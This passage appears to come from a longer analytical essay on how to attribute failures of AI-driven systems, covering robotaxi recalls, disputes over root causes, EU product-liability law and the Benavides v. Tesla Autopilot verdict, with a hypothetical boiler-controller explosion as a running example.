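In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems. NHTSA (2026) describes the defect in terms of behaviour: the software may let the car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the component as the whole fifth-generation driving system and appears to leave the cause blank. It does not show whether a model failed to recognise cones, a map was out of date or a planning rule failed to account for a warning. Waymo described the matter as an "area of improvement", according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

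The remedy was a software update from 16 June, according to a copy of the agency's summary titled *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). If the incidents that led to California's freeway ban in November involved updated cars, the update did not fully fix the defect. Outsiders would have little means of finding out why, because the defect was described only by how the cars behaved.

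Other recalls draw the defective product's boundary differently:

| Recall | What the manufacturer identified as defective |
|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023, articulated vehicles | Software that could mispredict how such vehicles move |
| Cruise, 2023, the dragging | The collision detection subsystem |
| Waymo, 2025, stopped school buses | Driving software released between two dates |
| Waymo, 2026, flooded roads | The driving system before operational changes on 20 April |

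The first comes closest to naming a model failure, but Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists only "NR" for both component and cause. The third follows the definition in Waymo (2025), which works because every car runs a known release.

The flooded-road recall has the widest boundary. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) distinguishes the recalled system from the later one by operational changes made that day. The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on the software, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Changing where and when the cars would drive could therefore turn a defective product into a safer one without changing the model.

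The recall after the dragging shows how a finding can be narrower than the original concern. NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars were careful enough around pedestrians. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) then placed the defect in the collision detection subsystem. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation because of that recall and because Cruise had stopped operating. The agency had analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions in which the car had tried to avoid the person, but it reached no finding on whether the cars were careful enough.

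Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the accident happened. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 5% to 39%. One accident cannot refute the estimate, but it makes the lowest rate, one collision per 100 million miles, look doubtful.

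### The dispute over root causes

Some safety researchers reject the search for a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argued that accidents in complex systems need several faults at once, none sufficient alone. He thought people name a single root cause because they need something specific to blame, not because they understand the failure. Leveson's STPA also starts from interactions between parts.

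The San Francisco accident supports them. Exponent called the misjudged side impact the "root cause" of the dragging and the mislabelled map a "contributing factor". But if the map had been right, the software would apparently have accepted the car's position as a proper place to stop, and the car would have stayed there. The dragging required both errors, and nothing in the sequence of events makes one of them the root cause.

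In the Tempe crash, an attentive driver, Volvo's braking system and better tracking would each probably have prevented the death. The usual test is whether the accident would have happened without a given fault, so it identifies all three faults as causes but cannot rank them.

Attributing an accident to an interaction between components does not identify who should make the repairs. If investigators spread the cause over a dozen factors, each organisation can blame the others. The need for repairs also gives a reason to rank causes, which the sequence of events alone does not. Correcting the map label would have fixed the problem on one street in San Francisco, whereas correcting the collision subsystem protects pedestrians wherever a map is wrong, and some map will always be wrong. Exponent's choice of root cause is therefore defensible as a decision about where to intervene.

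Although the objection is right about causes, investigators can still name who must act. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB described several connected failures and then made six recommendations, each to one of four bodies: Uber, Arizona, the federal vehicle regulator and the association of state vehicle authorities. After a boiler accident, an investigator could likewise ask the installer to separate the sampling tubes, the vendor to make the controller reject implausible oxygen readings, and the owner to check both. Whether any of them must pay damages is a separate question with its own tests.

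### How the verdict changes with the boundary

The four candidate boundaries for the boiler plant give different verdicts on the same events. In the two vehicle cases, each wider boundary adds failures to those above it:

| Boundary | Boiler plant with a cracked tube | Tempe | San Francisco, the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No failure | Misclassified Herzberg | Possibly lost track of the pedestrian's position |
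| The AI system | No failure | Discarded her past positions and held back the braking | Took a frontal impact for a side impact and used a wrong map |
| The machinery, with its sensors and safeguards | One tube misled the AI and the safeguard | Factory braking switched off | Lidar had a poor view close to the front of the car |
| All of this, with staff and companies | Somebody accepted the shared tube | Distracted driver, weak oversight | Car moved before remote staff could intervene |

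Each side in a dispute has an incentive to choose the row that favors it. The boiler vendor's expert would stop at the second row, where the controller did nothing wrong. In Tempe, Uber could have used the last row to blame the driver, who could have blamed the software using the first two. All of these statements would be accurate, so checking the facts more carefully would not settle the dispute.

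The investigator should therefore start with the widest boundary and report a finding for each part inside it, instead of a single verdict on the AI system. If somebody has been hurt and no part inside the boundary failed, either the cause came from outside, as the Nissan did, or the boundary is too narrow. In the boiler plant, an investigator using the second row would find no fault anywhere in the AI controller, even though the people upstairs have carbon monoxide poisoning and the cracked tube is still in the flue.

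## Who is legally liable for the damage

A court may order a company to pay for damage caused by a part it did not make, or for an entire injury that others helped to cause. Finding the cracked tube therefore does not settle who must compensate the people upstairs.

The EU's main law on dangerous products is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date to one day earlier than in the original text.

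Under the directive, an injured person needs to show only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

### What counts as the product

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Equipment installed in a building is also a product, although the building is not. Gas and electricity are products too, so gas can be defective under liability law, even though the auditor's scope statement listed its composition only as an assumption about the surroundings.

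A component is anything built into a product or connected to it, including a "related service", which is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If the boiler vendor calculated the gas-air ratio on its own servers, that service would be a component of the controller. The internet connection would not be a component, but a controller that became dangerous whenever the connection dropped could be defective.

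Courts must also consider how other products used with the one in question could foreseeably affect it. A vendor of boiler controls should know that oxygen sensors age, so a controller that gives the flame too little air whenever the sensor drifts may be defective. Warnings alone cannot make up for an unsafe design, because the European Union counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine user's lapse in concentration.

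Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. If a vendor builds such software into its controller, the vendor is liable for defects in it, rather than the volunteers who wrote it.

### Updates and modifications

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control, so the boiler vendor remains liable for defects in each model it sends.

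A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability if the damage relates to a part that the modification did not affect. Product safety law defines a substantial modification, so a contractor who becomes the provider of a controller under Article 25 of the AI Act by loosening its limits would usually also become liable as its manufacturer.

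A substantial modification also creates a new product in law. Substantial retraining in 2027 could therefore bring a controller sold in 2025 under the new directive. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's first sale, and a substantial modification restarts the ten years, but an ordinary update does not. If a vendor sells a controller in 2027 and sends a dangerous update in 2038, under a plan that the original assessment covered, anyone the update injures may already be too late to claim for the controller. A lawyer could argue that the update is itself a new product, but the directive does not clearly settle whether it is.

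### Proving a defect in a complex system

A tenant injured by the boiler would have no access to the model's versions or logs. Once the tenant has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example because it lacks a logging function that the law requires;
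- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not expect claimants to explain how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by rerunning the model on the recorded inputs and showing that its ratios were safe.

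### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws putting the directive into effect. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

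If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but some old defences may still apply.

The national laws will also differ. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, or later while they still controlled the product. Finland excludes this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making the presumption easier to establish in complex cases, which Reed Smith thinks may conflict with the directive.

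None of this covers an owner who merely runs the plant badly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim against a careless owner therefore still depends on national law, without the proposed rules on disclosure and presumption.

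### An explosion at the boiler plant

Suppose the vendor sells its controller in 2027, together with an oxygen sensor from another company, and a contractor fits both to the boilers. A year later, the vendor sends a retrained model that leaves too little air at low loads. The sensor has a manufacturing fault and reads too high, so the model cuts the air further and the flame in one boiler goes out. The burner safeguard would have shut off the gas, but a technician had bypassed it for maintenance and forgotten to restore it. Gas collects in the boiler and explodes when the burner restarts, injuring a tenant and the technician.

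| Possible defendant | Basis of the claim | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Controller vendor | Directive: the controller, its retrained model and the sensor sold with it | The controller was as safe as people could expect |
| Sensor maker | Directive: a defective component | The controller's design caused the problem, not the sensor |
| Safeguard maker | Directive, if the design let a bypass continue unnoticed | The safeguard gave adequate warning of the bypass |
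| Boiler maker | Directive, if the boiler was defective or the boiler maker approved the controller's integration | Making a connection technically possible is not approval |
| Contractor | Directive after a substantial modification; otherwise national negligence law | The contractor followed the vendor's instructions |
| Plant owner and technician | National law on negligence, premises or employment | The owner had sound bypass rules; the technician had poor instructions |

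The tenant's simplest claim is against the vendor. Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming a third party, in this case the technician. The injured person's own fault can reduce that liability, so the technician might receive less than the tenant, or nothing.

The company that owns the building cannot use the directive to recover the cost of its boiler room, which was wrecked in the explosion. Only natural persons can claim for their losses, and the directive does not cover property used exclusively for business. The company would have to rely on its contracts or national law.

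#### Dividing the cost

If both products were defective, the vendor and the sensor maker are jointly and severally liable, so the tenant can collect the full amount from either. Suppose the tenant loses €1 million, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the vendor, 20% to the sensor maker and 30% to the owner. If the vendor pays everything, it can seek €200,000 from the sensor maker and, where national law allows, €300,000 from the owner. That would leave the vendor bearing €500,000 of the loss, or perhaps €700,000 if the sensor maker is bankrupt.

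Contracts can change this division. If the owner had promised to cover all losses during a bypass, the vendor might recover much more from the owner. But no contract between the companies can reduce what the tenant may claim from a manufacturer.

The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small firm whose software it builds into its product. If a ten-person company had made the boiler model under such an agreement, the vendor would pay that company's share of the compensation, though the tenant could still sue the company directly.

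### Benavides v. Tesla

A US jury divided responsibility between an operator and a manufacturer in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit, and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

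The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds, or 46 metres, before the crash. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up, and that he knew driving safely was his job. But in the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he had often responded by parking briefly and switching Autopilot back on. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but he could still turn it on on this road.

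In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

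Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash and that no 2019 car could have prevented it. The judge refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026), Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July supporting Tesla. They want the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to a little under $130 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

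#### Whether Tesla's third was justified

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, it did not monitor them closely enough, and the car did not brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla's best evidence concerns the braking. Its expert had tested other manufacturers' 2019 cars, and Tesla argued that none could have avoided the crash at that speed. But such tests don't show whether Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that road or for a driver with 23 strikeouts.

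Causation is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. Their experts accepted that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. The jury evidently thought Autopilot had made him more careless. That is plausible, given what he believed the car would do, but nobody can prove how he would have driven without Autopilot.

The rule on sharing liability also affects how much a manufacturer owes. Under the Florida verdict, Tesla owes only its own third of the compensation. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the injured people full compensation and would have to recover the driver's share itself, though the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

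### One manufacturer for the whole, or each party for its part

The case for holding the final manufacturer liable for the whole product is partly practical. Suppose the explosion destroys the boiler's logs, and experts think the controller, the sensor and the safeguard are about equally likely to have been defective. The tenant might be unable to show that any one of them was "likely" to be defective. If a single manufacturer had sold the whole plant, the tenant would not need to show which part was at fault. That manufacturer could also have tested the parts together, rejected a poor sensor and insured itself against the remaining risk.

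The opposite view is that whoever controls a part should pay for the damage it causes, because they can prevent its failures. The sensor maker can improve its factory, the vendor can test new models, and the owner can enforce the bypass rules. If the vendor pays for all the damage, the owner has less reason to supervise the technician.

Business groups add that broad liability discourages innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the Tesla verdict turns manufacturers into insurers against reckless use and will lead them to leave out safety features. It also warns that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false stops and rear-end collisions, which is a serious engineering objection. The innovation argument is weaker against the other two alleged defects, because restricting where Autopilot works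 and who may use it would limit the feature without penalising Tesla for offering it.

The EU's combination is better than either rule alone. The injured person can collect full compensation from one liable manufacturer, and the companies can then divide the cost according to their control over each part. The owner still has most of the incentive to be careful, as long as national law or a contract lets the manufacturer recover the owner's share.

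Holding the final manufacturer liable works only if there is one, and a building often has none. For example, if the burner controller and the ventilation AI were sold separately, a tenant poisoned because of how they interact must show either that one product was defective because its maker should have foreseen the other, or that the owner was negligent in running them together.
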